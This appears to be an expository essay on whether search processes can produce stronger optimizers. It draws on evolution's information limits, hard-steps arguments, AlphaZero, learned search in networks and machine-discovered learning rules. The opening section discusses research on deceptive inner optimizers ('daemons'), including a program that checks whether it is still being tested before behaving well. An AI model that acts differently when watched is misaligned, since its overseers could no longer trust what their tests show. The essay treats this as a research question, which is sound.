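In *Open question* (2018), Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon", an optimizer that solves the problem only because doing so serves some other aim. His intuition was that it couldn't, so a strict enough demand for efficiency would rule out daemons. A daemon uses some of its logic gates to work out whether it should solve the problem. If the answer is always yes, a smaller circuit could leave out this reasoning and just solve the problem.

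For example, if 50,000 of a circuit's 10 million gates do this reasoning, removing them leaves a circuit of 9.95 million gates that performs equally well, so the original wasn't the smallest. The smaller circuit is also safer, since it lacks the reasoning that could lead it to predict badly on purpose.

This is not yet a proof, because the reasoning about motives may be too entangled with the useful work to remove. Christiano points out that a daemon could be encrypted, in which case no efficient procedure would turn it into a smaller circuit. A proof would have to show that the smaller circuit exists without giving a practical way to build it, and it would need a precise definition of a daemon, which nobody had. He didn't think the answer would settle much about real training, which almost always involves a preference for simplicity, but he hoped that looking for it would produce useful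 concepts.

In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, Hubinger (2019) gave the partial answer that the smallest circuit can be unsafe if it contains a search of its own. Suppose the smallest circuit that does well enough on all of a varied set of tasks, such as classifying images after seeing some labelled examples, works by searching for a suitable program and then running it. Suppose also that on at least one task, the program it finds is deceptive. The tasks can be combined into one large task that begins by drawing one of them at random. Doing well enough on the large task means doing well enough on average across the set, so the same circuit is still the smallest, and it sometimes runs a deceptive program.

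Christiano's shortcut doesn't remove this program, because a small or fast search need not find a small or fast program. Suppose one search takes 1 second and finds a program that runs for 2 seconds, while a more thorough search takes 10 seconds and finds one that runs for 1. The first combination takes 3 seconds and the second takes 11, so a penalty on total time favours the first. The slower program could spend its extra second working out whether it is still being tested.

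One commenter doubted that the smallest circuit would search at all. People use machine learning only when they don't know how to write the solution directly, but the smallest circuit could have the solutions built in. Hubinger replied that this takes too many gates when there are many tasks. If each stored solution takes 10,000 gates and a circuit that learns takes 5 million, the learning circuit is smaller once there are more than 500 tasks. The commenter accepted that a plain table would be larger than a search but still expected well-chosen rules to be smaller, much as the critics of inner search had argued about trained networks.

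Another commenter noticed that the proof never uses the assumption that the circuit searches. It assumes only that the smallest circuit for some set of tasks behaves deceptively on one of them. Hubinger includes the search to make such a circuit plausible, but doesn't prove that one exists for any natural set of tasks. To avoid the problem, the penalty would have to make the circuit's own search apply the same penalty to the programs it considers, and so on for any searches inside those. Hubinger calls this "forwarding the guarantee" and leaves open which objectives, if any, could achieve it.

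## What evolution shows

Natural selection, unlike Hubinger's hypothetical deceptive circuit, is a real case of a search process finding programs that search. Organisms reproduce with small changes, and those that leave more offspring become more common. Selection produced people, who can model the world and plan, though it can do neither itself. The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec have argued that engineers should therefore be able to produce human-level intelligence too. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) ask how strongly this one success supports that conclusion.

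### Where people do better than selection

People improve designs much faster than evolution does. A human generation takes about 25 years, and a useful mutation needs many generations to spread. An engineer can draw two bridges, calculate the load on each and discard one in an afternoon.

People can also accept a loss now for a gain later, as when an aircraft company spends ten years on parts that don't fly. Selection can't favour a change for its usefulness a thousand generations later, so it can't deliberately accumulate the 900 bits of groundwork that the inner optimizer in an earlier example needed.

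People have more general abilities than any other animal. A beaver builds dams and a bee builds combs, but neither can build what the other does, while people can build both. People also build things that no lineage has evolved, such as rockets.

Selection is still far ahead in the number of trials. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by the computer scientist Eric Baum that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have lived on Earth. If ten billion people each tried one design a second, they would need about 3 trillion years to match even the lower number. If the comparison allows billions of years, selection's range also includes everything that people can do, because it can produce people first. This repeats the containment argument, which doesn't account for how long selection takes to produce people.

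### How many bits selection can supply

In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), the geneticist Motoo Kimura defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that it would arise by chance. Yudkowsky later measured optimization power the same way.

The simplest limit on selection comes from counting survivors. If each pair of parents has 16 children and two survive to breed, selection has kept one in eight, which is 3 bits. Yudkowsky uses this example in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* and puts the rate for mammals at roughly 1 bit per generation, shared among all the genes under selection in the whole population. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, restates a 1995 result that the rate is "typically a small fraction of a bit per generation".

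At 1 bit per generation, selection could have added only about 240,000 bits in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. That is 30 kilobytes, or about 5,000 words of plain text. The limit is higher for species that lose more of their young. If an animal lays a million eggs and two survive, the same calculation gives 19 bits per generation. *No Speed Limit For Evolution* objects to Worden on the grounds that some organisms face enormous selection pressure.

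The physicist David MacKay found that sex can raise the rate much further. In his model, each of G genes is either good or bad, fitness is the number of good ones, and the less fit half of the offspring die. The simple count makes this 1 bit per generation. But each child gets a new mixture of its parents' genes, so keeping the fitter half slightly improves the odds at every gene at once, and the gain is of the order of √G bits per generation. With 10,000 genes, half of them good at the start, nearly all are good after around 250 generations, which works out to about 40 bits per generation.

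Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a general limit that explains the disagreement. They compare how a population is likely to turn out with selection and without it, and measure the difference in bits. Their cost of selection, C, measures how unevenly the members of the population reproduce. If half of them have all the offspring, in equal numbers, C is 1 bit. The limit is

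bits gained per generation ≤ k · N · C

where N is the size of the population, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. Kimura and Worden had put the limit at about C, without the factor N.

The older figure is right when selection is extremely strong. Suppose one individual in a population of 100 carries a good new gene, which has a 1 in 100 chance of taking over by luck alone. If only that individual breeds, the gene takes over at once. Selection has gained log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, at a cost of 6.6. Most of that cost comes from making the gene spread unusually fast, which adds nothing to the final result. Weak selection can gain up to N bits per unit of cost.

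One simulation shows how little information each gene has to contribute. It modeled 40 organisms with 1,000 genes each, where each good gene raised fitness by 1%. Selection moved the odds at each gene only slightly away from even, which amounts to 0.088 bits per gene. Together the genes held 88 bits, and maintaining them required 0.0012 bits per generation.

The limit is 600 bits per generation for a population of 10,000 and a cost of 0.03. Over a million generations, this would fill 10% of the human genome. Hledík and colleagues doubt that this much information accumulated, because some selection was probably strong and therefore wasteful, and changing conditions may have reversed earlier gains.

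### What a genome holds and what a brain learns

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs with four possibilities each, so it can hold at most 6 billion bits. The useful content is probably much smaller, because less than 15% of the genome is under detectable selection. Mahoney estimated that a human brain requires about 10 million bits of genetic information and can learn about a billion bits.

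| Quantity | Bits |
|---|---|
| Added by selection since the split from chimpanzees, at 1 bit per generation | 240,000 |
| Genetic information for a brain (Mahoney) | 10 million |
| Added by selection since the split, at 600 bits per generation | 144 million |
| Learned by one brain (Mahoney) | 1 billion |
| Most that the genome can hold | 6 billion |

Mahoney's figures are rough, but the genome clearly can't list the connections of an adult brain. The brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, and storing even one bit for each would take 170,000 times the genome's capacity. Genes specify how a brain grows and learns, and much of the remaining information comes through the senses. A person can therefore know far more than selection put into the genome. This doesn't conflict with the limit on what a closed search can output, because both evolution and a growing child receive information from outside.

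Even a very strict limit of a tenth of a bit per generation leaves time for Mahoney's 10 million bits, which would take 100 million generations. Our ancestors have had nervous systems for at least 560 million years, which is long enough if generations averaged about five years and most of the selection acted on brains.

### What the search cost

Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computation needed to repeat this search on a computer. Most of the cost is in testing candidates, since a brain has to develop and act before its quality shows. They start with 10¹⁹ insects alive at any time, give each the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, and multiply by ten to cover other animals. This makes 10²⁵ neurons. To get through a billion years of evolution in one year, the computer has to run them a billion times faster than real life. A simple model of a neuron takes 1,000 operations per simulated second,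 so the total is

10²⁵ × 10⁹ × 10³ = 10³⁷ operations per second

for a whole year. The fastest computer in 2012 managed 10¹⁶. Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, depending on how detailed the neurons are. The lower end looks too low by a factor of 1,000, since even one operation per neuron per second would give 10³⁴.

An engineer might need far less computation than evolution used. Much of natural selection, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, had nothing to do with intelligence. Selection often worked against bigger brains too, because they use more energy and take longer to mature. Shulman and Bostrom say that selecting for intelligence directly, and avoiding other waste, might reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. But their estimate leaves out bodies and surroundings, which already existed for evolution and which a computer would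 have to simulate.

The same neuron count gives a rough idea of how much more people achieve than evolution does for the resources they use. People have produced mathematics, medicine and spaceflight with a tiny fraction of the neural activity that evolution used. If 100 billion people have lived for an average of 30 years, with 100 billion neurons each, all human thought amounts to about one part in 30 billion of the neural activity in a billion years of evolution.

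### One success and an unknown number of failures

Natural selection didn't reliably produce optimizers that pursue what it selected for. It favoured traits that led to more descendants, but people want many other things, and hundreds of millions of them use contraception.

It is harder to tell how often a search like this produces a strong optimizer at all. Shulman and Bostrom point out that whether human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where it evolved. Because of this observation selection effect, the fact that intelligence evolved on Earth doesn't show how likely it was to evolve.

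Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. One of them discovers that her room is among the first ten. Under the self-sampling assumption, she reasons as if she were a random pick from all the people who exist. She was certain to be in one of those rooms if the coin landed heads, but had a 1% chance if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. Under the self-indication assumption, she also treats her existence as evidence that there are more people. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before she learns about her room. The 1% chance cancels that factor, so the two outcomes are equally likely again.

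On the self-indication assumption, our existence favours the hypothesis that intelligence evolves often over the hypothesis that it evolves rarely by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰. No realistic evidence from biology could outweigh that. But the assumption also makes it certain that there are infinitely many observers like us, provided this had a nonzero prior probability. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has to give up the assumption, and the factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ with it. On the self-sampling assumption alone, the fact that people evolved is not evidence for either hypothesis, and only the details of how they evolved can be.

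### Hard steps

One of those details is timing. The physicist Brandon Carter pointed out in 1983 that humans took a large part of the Earth's habitable lifetime to appear, about 4.4 billion years out of 5.5 billion on more recent estimates. Carter saw no reason why evolution should typically take about as long as a planet stays habitable. If it were typically much faster, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. He concluded that it is typically much slower, and that we are a rare exception. On his account, our evolution included one or more hard steps, which *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines as steps that are "against the odds within the allowed time".

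If a step takes T years on average, and T is much longer than the available time t, the chance that it happens in time is about t/T. The chance of completing n such steps in a row is proportional to tⁿ. So among planets where all n steps happen within 5.5 billion years, the share that finish within 4.4 billion is

(4.4/5.5)ⁿ = 0.8ⁿ

| Hard steps | Share of successful planets that finish this early |
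|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1% |

The timing therefore counts strongly against dozens of hard steps, but it doesn't show how hard each one was. The economist Robin Hanson compares the steps to locks that someone must pick by trial and error within an hour. Three of the locks take 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. In the rare attempts that open every lock in time, these three take about equally long, perhaps 15 to 20 minutes each. A lock that took a million years on average would take about as long in those attempts. So four hard steps could mean that one planet in 10,000 succeeds, or one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

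The model suggests when the hard steps occurred. If there were five, and the last was the origin of our species, each of the other four was equally likely to have come at any earlier time. The chance that any of those four came in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is then only about 0.5%. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one hard step has occurred since that split.

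*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in February 2025) explains the timing without any hard steps. The most popular candidates for hard steps are the origins of life, of photosynthesis that releases oxygen, of complex cells, of animals and of *Homo sapiens*. People regard these as improbable mainly because each seems to have happened only once. But the first lineage to make such a step may have taken all the available space and kept others out, or other lineages may have made it and died out. For example, an amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic structures around 100 million years ago, long after the ancestors of plants did. Only three such species are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know that this had happened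 twice.

Mills and colleagues attribute the long wait to the environment. People need at least 53% of today's oxygen level, which the atmosphere has reliably had for only about the last 400 million years. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, people appeared less than a third of the way through the period in which they could live, so Carter has no coincidence to explain. By the same arithmetic as before, three hard steps would all be completed that early in the period only about 2% of the time.

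This doesn't show that intelligence is common, and Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted Carter. The rise of oxygen could have been luck, and nobody knows how typical the Earth's starting conditions were. The team proposes looking for oxygen and signs of technology on other planets, which would provide evidence that doesn't depend on our existence.

Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) argue in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* that the hardest steps were the genetic code and symbolic language. A genetic code is useless without machinery to read it, and a cell needs the code to build that machinery, so the two had to develop together. The paper's claim that such steps are rare is still a conjecture.

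### Crows and octopuses

Intelligence outside our own ancestry is better evidence, because we would be here to observe whether or not it had evolved. Octopuses evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools, although our last common ancestor with them was a tiny worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools. One named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants are a third example.

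If getting from the worm to this level had taken extraordinary luck, we would expect only our own line to have reached it. So these animals are strong evidence that there was no very hard step between simple nervous systems and clever animals. They are weaker evidence about how hard it was to evolve what all these lineages share. Neurons may have been very hard to evolve, or the common ancestor may have had an obscure gene that made later brains possible.

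The animal evidence also doesn't show how hard it is to get from a crow's abilities to a person's. A crow's brain may work in a way that doesn't scale up, just as a chess program can't easily be extended to other tasks. The absence of other living species at the human level is weak evidence that the step is hard, because the first species to reach that level tends to take over the niche. People may have driven their closest relatives, such as the Neanderthals, to extinction.

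### Whether culture did the work

Natural selection may explain only part of what people can do now. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, points out that people made the gains from agriculture, science and computers without being able to enlarge or redesign their brains. The engineers who sent astronauts to the Moon had much the same brains as people who had only stone tools. On this view, selection produced a good learner, and most of the later gains came from culture. Culture is itself a search process, in which people try out practices and copy those that seem to work.

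Learning is also much faster than selection. Mahoney estimates that a brain can learn a billion bits in a lifetime, compared with the 1 to 600 bits that selection might add per generation. Most of what a cat learns is lost when it dies, but people can pass on much of what they know. *No Speed Limit For Evolution* criticises Worden's limit for leaving this out. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes a progression from genes to individual learning, society and science, with more frequent and efficient feedback at each stage.

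In the model in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), selection alone can only spread behaviour that some individuals already have, so adaptation can take arbitrarily long if those individuals are rare at first. Suppose one person in a million has the best behaviour, and their descendants increase 1% faster per generation than everyone else. Those descendants would take about 1,400 generations, or 35,000 years, to become half the population. If people can learn the behaviour and pass it on, it can spread without one family having to outbreed the rest.

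Culture still needs a suitable brain, since chimpanzees that grow up among people don't learn algebra. Natural selection had to produce a brain that could take part in a culture, and the language threshold that Prokopenko and colleagues describe may have been part of that. But if most human capability comes from culture, then the optimizer that far exceeds natural selection is an organised society rather than an individual, because a person who grew up alone would invent very little.

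It also means that natural selection only had to find a learner that could start a faster search, not anything as capable as a modern engineer. Finding that learner may have taken few enough bits to fit even the 240,000-bit limit. Selection did not directly favor most of the abilities that followed, including the ones that most clearly put people ahead of it. For example, none of our ancestors had more children because they could do quantum physics.

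## What trained and discovered programs show

Engineers can repeat a computer search, count its successes and measure the resources it used, whereas nobody can rerun evolution to see how often it produces anything like a person. One of the clearest cases is AlphaZero, a program that Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) at DeepMind presented in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. It applies the idea behind Ashby's chess machine on a far larger scale, and the same method works for Go and for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

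### AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a tree search. Given a position, the network assigns each move a probability and estimates the result of the game. The tree search explores possible continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that the search hasn't tried much yet. DeepMind's programmers wrote the tree search. Training adjusts only the network, which starts with random settings and no information about good play.

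During training, AlphaZero plays against itself and simulates 800 continuations before each move, which takes about 40 milliseconds in chess. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, but the second leads to better positions, so the search spends 160, 600 and 40 simulations on them. Training then shifts the network's probabilities towards 20%, 75% and 5%. It also shifts the estimated result towards the actual one. Apart from a small penalty on large settings, training reduces

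(z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here z is the result of the game (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and v is the network's estimate of z. For each move, π is the share of the search's simulations given to that move and p is the network's probability for it.

The search plays better than the network alone because it applies the rules exactly and averages the network's estimates over many later positions, so some errors cancel out. The network learns to suggest immediately the moves that the search took 800 simulations to find, so the next search starts from better suggestions.

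To train its chess program, DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips called TPUs for nine hours to play 44 million training games, and a few dozen newer TPUs to adjust the network. The finished program plays on one machine with four TPUs. Playing the training games on that machine would have taken about 15 months, so a program that had to train from scratch there before playing would need more than a year to make its first move.

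The final version of the paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), reports a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, and Stockfish about 60 million. AlphaZero still beat Stockfish with a tenth of the thinking time, examining about one position for every 10,000 of Stockfish's. But AlphaZero spends much more computation on each position, and the programs ran on different hardware. AlphaZero used four TPUs, each of which Google DeepMind (2018) compares in speed to a commodity graphics card, while Stockfish used only ordinary processors. So the match doesn't show which program plays better with the same amount of computation.

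To judge whether AlphaZero is more capable than the search that produced it, a fairer opponent than Stockfish is the same tree search on the same machine before training, when the network's suggestions were random. AlphaZero is far stronger than that version within any realistic time limit. But there is no position it can play well that exhaustive search couldn't, because a search through every possible continuation would play perfect chess if it had enough time.

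AlphaZero's training is reliable in the sense that it works on most runs, since Silver and colleagues report similar performance in all their independent runs. The earlier program AlphaGo Zero kept a new network only if it won 55% of its games against the best one so far. AlphaZero always continued with the latest network, without this test, and still won 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero.

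People gave the program the rules, a network layout suited to a board, a way of encoding moves and a limit on the length of games, but no human games or values for the pieces. They also supplied the typical number of legal moves, which sets how much the program experiments. When its random choices are pseudo-random, the training is a closed search, so its success is a practical counterexample to Troynikov's argument against self-improvement.

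### Search that nobody programmed

AlphaZero doesn't show that training can produce an optimizer from scratch, because programmers wrote its tree search. To find a mesa-optimizer, researchers have to look inside networks for a search learned during training.

In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues examined the neural network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, without its tree search. In positions where the network finds a single best line of play, they could predict its second move in that line from its internal activity with 92% accuracy. To test whether the network uses this information, they overwrote the activity at the square where that second move would land, and the network often missed the right move in the current position. So the network looks ahead, at least in positions that call for it. But it takes much less to follow one promising line a few moves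 deep than to compare many lines, and the researchers deliberately chose positions that were hard to solve without looking ahead.

The evidence is stronger for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) studied a network that repeats its computation several times before each move. They found that it builds an internal plan of where each box will go, working forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When they altered the plan, the network's moves changed to match. The network also solved more puzzles when it had extra time to compute, as one would expect of a program that searches.

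Another kind of inner optimizer improves a single answer instead of comparing several. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2023 that one layer of a simplified transformer, the type of network behind language models, can carry out a step of gradient descent on examples in its input. Suppose the examples are the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the network has to predict what goes with 3. Gradient descent could fit the rule y = w · x, starting from w = 0. With a step size of 0.2, the first step gives

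w = 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 2

and the prediction is 2 × 3 = 6. The layer multiplies each example's output by how well its input matches the new one, and adds up the results:

0.2 × (2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)) = 6

The two calculations agree for any set of examples. When von Oswald and colleagues trained small networks on problems like this, the networks behaved much like gradient descent, and some learned the same settings the researchers had worked out by hand. Researchers dispute whether large language models do the same. Lingfeng Shen, Aayush Mishra and Daniel Khashabi found in 2023 that changing the order of the examples affects language models and gradient descent differently.

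A language model's search is easier to see when the model writes out its reasoning. Achille and Soatto describe a model looking for the largest zero of x³ + 5x² − 74x + 120. It applies a theorem that limits the whole-number candidates to 32, tries 1 and −1, and then finds that 2 works. This reduces the problem to a quadratic equation, which gives the answer 5. The model generates options, checks them and uses a known result to avoid checking most of them. Nobody programmed this procedure, though the model learned from text in which people solve problems the same way.

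### New ability or better odds

Companies improve such reasoning with reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes successful kinds of attempts more likely. It isn't clear whether this adds new ability or only "sharpens" the model, so that it more often gives answers it could already produce.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tests this by letting the model before reinforcement learning, called the base model, try each problem many times. The measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

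1 − (1 − p)^k

The paper finds that base models already produce correct answers within 128 or 1,024 attempts. A later paper, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), summarizes the result as showing that training often raises the success rate on the first attempt but doesn't increase, and sometimes reduces, the number of problems solved when many attempts are allowed.

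To see how both can happen, suppose training raises the chance of solving an easier problem from 1% to 50% per attempt, but lowers the chance of solving a harder one from 0.1% to 0.001% because the model stops using an unusual approach that rarely succeeded.

| Model | Average success, 1 attempt | Average success, 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.55% | 82% |
| After reinforcement learning | 25% | 51% |

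Pass@k can exaggerate what the base model can do, because guessing also succeeds eventually. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, 1,024 random guesses include the right one 64% of the time. The 2025 paper therefore adds manual checks for mathematics and uses coding problems, where a program must pass a set of tests.

Even if training only raises the probability of answers the model could already give, the trained model can be much more capable within a fixed number of attempts. On the easier problem, it needs two attempts on average, compared with 100 before training. It is also more useful when nobody can check the answers.

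The word "sharpening" can also be misleading. A player who picks legal moves at random has some chance of playing any game that AlphaZero has won. With 35 choices at each turn, the chance of 40 particular moves in a row is about 1 in 10⁶². AlphaZero's training clearly added ability, even though in this sense it only made good games more likely. A language model likewise gives nearly every possible text some probability, however small. The dispute is about whether reinforcement learning can find solutions so unlikely that the base model would never produce them in practice.

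The 2026 paper explains that standard training has difficulty with this because it has nothing to reinforce when all of the model's attempts at a problem fail. The model therefore learns least from problems just beyond its reach. The paper argues that a curriculum, meaning a planned order of training problems, can overcome this. For example, suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a problem, each with a one in a million chance of success. Only about one in 62,500 such sets of attempts will include a success. If easier problems first teach the model a method that raises the chance to 1% per attempt, about 15% of sets will. A search gains the same advantage when each part of an optimizer is useful by itself, but here whoever designs the curriculum has to supply the intermediate problems.

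### A learning rule found by machine

The rule by which a program learns from rewards is also an optimizer, and people have usually designed it. DQN, a well-known example, trains a network to estimate the future reward of each action. Researchers at DeepMind used a search to find a new rule instead (Oh, Kemaev et al., 2025).

Their search works on two levels. At the lower level, many programs called agents each learn to play a different game, all using the same learning rule. The rule is a neural network that takes an agent's actions, rewards and predictions as input and outputs targets towards which the agent should adjust. At the upper level, the search starts with a random rule, estimates how small changes to it would have affected the agents' rewards, and changes it accordingly. The researchers assign no meaning to some of the agents' predictions, but by the end of the search these had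 come to anticipate events such as large rewards.

A search using 57 Atari games produced Disco57, which the team tested on two other collections of game-like tasks, ProcGen and DMLab-30. Adding those collections to the search produced Disco103. The team then tested both versions on three more games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that the discovered rules beat or compete with the best existing methods on several challenging benchmarks.

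Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, says that finding Disco57 took about 34.2 billion steps of play. Finding Disco103 took 2,048 processor cores 60 hours. The published Atari tests gave each agent 200 million steps. If Disco57 let agents reach the same level in half as many, it would save 100 million steps per agent, and after 342 agents the savings would equal the steps used to find it, assuming both counts use the same unit.

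Independent tests on smaller problems are less favourable. Gaspard trained five agents with each rule on each of six tasks. The table below shows the average final scores, where higher is better.

| Task | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −97 | −82 |
| Lunar Lander | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 441 | 389 |

DQN does better on four of the six. These agents had small networks, read the Atari games' memory instead of the screen, and trained for only 4 million steps, so the test is weak evidence about the large agents DeepMind developed the rule for. It does show that the rule's advantage depends on the conditions.

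Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, also found mixed results and showed that comparisons can easily mislead. In one test, agents learn to catch a falling ball, and then the left and right controls are swapped. Disco103 seemed to recover much better than DQN, by 0.516 on a normalised score, but DQN was still learning from a large store of experience recorded before the swap. When Luo gave both rules equally large stores, DQN led by 0.090, and clearing its store at the swap increased its lead to 0.315.

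The discovered rule may need less adjustment by people. In tasks with several agents, *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) compared Disco103 with MAPPO, a rule designed by people. Choosing better settings raised MAPPO's scores by 0.06 and 0.12 on two tasks, but raised Disco103's by less than 0.02 on each. This saves work when Disco103 performs well, but changing its settings is unlikely to help when it performs badly.

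It isn't known how often such a search succeeds. Oh and colleagues made their search fully deterministic, so repeating it exactly gives the same rule. This helps others check the work, but doesn't show what would happen from a different random start. Disco57 and Disco103 are two successes, but they used overlapping sets of games. Gaspard ran a much smaller search, using 16 randomly generated games and about 616 hours of graphics-card time. On all 26 games tested, the resulting rule taught agents better than the random rule it started from, but it was worse than DQN on most. As Gaspard notes, one run can't show how reliable the method is.

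The search produced a rule that is sometimes better than the ones people have designed, but it used a human-designed, gradient-based learning method. People also supplied the games, the rewards and the general form of the rule.

### Programs that a language model rewrites

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system of the same name that searches among ordinary computer programs. It resembles the route company's process, with a language model making the changes. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a programmer provides instructions, a first version of the code and an evaluator that scores candidates. The system picks programs from its database, has a language model modify them, runs the results and keeps the best correct ones. To preserve variety, it can divide the database into separate populations or keep the best program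 of each of several types.

The language model's training on human code gives the search a large advantage over random edits, most of which would stop a program from running. The model instead proposes edits that a programmer might try. In no-free-lunch terms, much of the fit between this search and its problems comes from the people who wrote that code.

Matrix multiplication, a basic operation in scientific computing, shows what such a search can find. The usual way to multiply two 2×2 matrices takes 8 multiplications of numbers, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with 7. Applying his method twice handles 4×4 matrices with 49 multiplications instead of 64. DeepMind's earlier system AlphaTensor, described in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, treated the search for better methods as a single-player game. The game starts with a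 table of numbers representing the whole task. Each move subtracts a simple pattern that stands for one multiplication, and the player loses a point per move. If every number in the table reaches zero, the moves form a correct method.

AlphaEvolve later found a method for multiplying 4×4 matrices of complex numbers that uses 48 multiplications. Applied repeatedly to matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, it needs about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method. This program is faster than those people had found, but it isn't an optimizer, because it follows a fixed list of steps.

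Some of AlphaEvolve's other finds are closer to optimizers. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists scheduling work in data centres among AlphaEvolve's uses, and Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that critical parts of Google's infrastructure now run algorithms that the system optimized. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* describes a more direct example, VAD-CFR. This is a new version of a method that learns to play games with hidden information, such as poker, by tracking how much better other choices would have done. According to the same source, the algorithms AlphaEvolve found in this area outperform the best existing ones.

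Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on about 75% of more than 50 open problems in mathematics and beat it on about 20%. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system of the same kind that equals or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks, so this success doesn't depend on one company's models. But these figures measure success across problems, not across repeated runs on the same problem, and researchers naturally choose problems that suit the method.

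People also contribute more than the list of inputs suggests. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically provides the evaluator. Writing an evaluator that rewards the right thing can be most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering hidden constraints and revising the scoring before the search produced valid solutions.

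In November 2026 DeepMind applied a related approach to quantum computing, using a proof checker instead of test runs because many quantum circuits are too large for today's computers to test. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) describes a system that combines teams of AI agents with mathematical proofs of correctness. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *谷歌Gemini 4智能体优化量子算法* (2026), reports that the agents were Gemini 4 models and that the language Lean checked each improvement, as it did for the 3-SAT algorithms. Researchers chose the direction of the work, specified the problems and supervised the agents.

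The largest gain was a 290-fold speedup in a routine for computing the arcsine. For a circuit that models nuclear fusion, the agents achieved an 11.8-fold reduction on a measure that combines the number of operations with the number of qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. The circuit would still need a future machine, with 4,338 error-corrected qubits instead of 5,650. The agents also made one implementation of Grover's algorithm 2.57 times faster. This algorithm is itself a search method, which finds a marked item among N unsorted ones in about √N steps.

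## Whether self-improvement compounds

For gains to compound, each improvement has to make the process better at finding the next one. A faster version of Grover's algorithm doesn't help the agents that found it, because they don't run on quantum computers. AlphaZero can't train a chess program, and the route company's planner can't write another planner. In each case, a search produced a strong optimizer once, but that optimizer does a different job from the search that produced it.

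### Von Neumann's critical size

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann wondered why machines seemed able to make only things simpler than themselves, when living things reproduce and evolve into more complicated forms. His answer, quoted in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), was that there is a "critical size" below which each machine builds a simpler one, and above which machines can build others more complex than themselves. By complexity he meant "the potentiality to do things", which is closer to capability than to Kolmogorov complexity.

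Von Neumann also designed a machine that could at least build its equal. It has a builder that assembles any machine from a coded description, a copier that duplicates descriptions without interpreting them, and a controller. The machine carries a description of these three parts. To reproduce, it copies the description, builds a new machine from one copy and attaches the other copy to the result. The description does not have to include itself, which would lead to an infinite regress, because the machine uses it once as instructions and once as something to copy.

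The machine can also have a fourth part that does some useful job, and random errors can change the description. An error in the builder or copier usually ends the line, but an error in the fourth part passes to every descendant, and selection can keep it if it helps. A line of such machines can therefore become more capable, but this depends on errors and selection, without which every copy would be identical.

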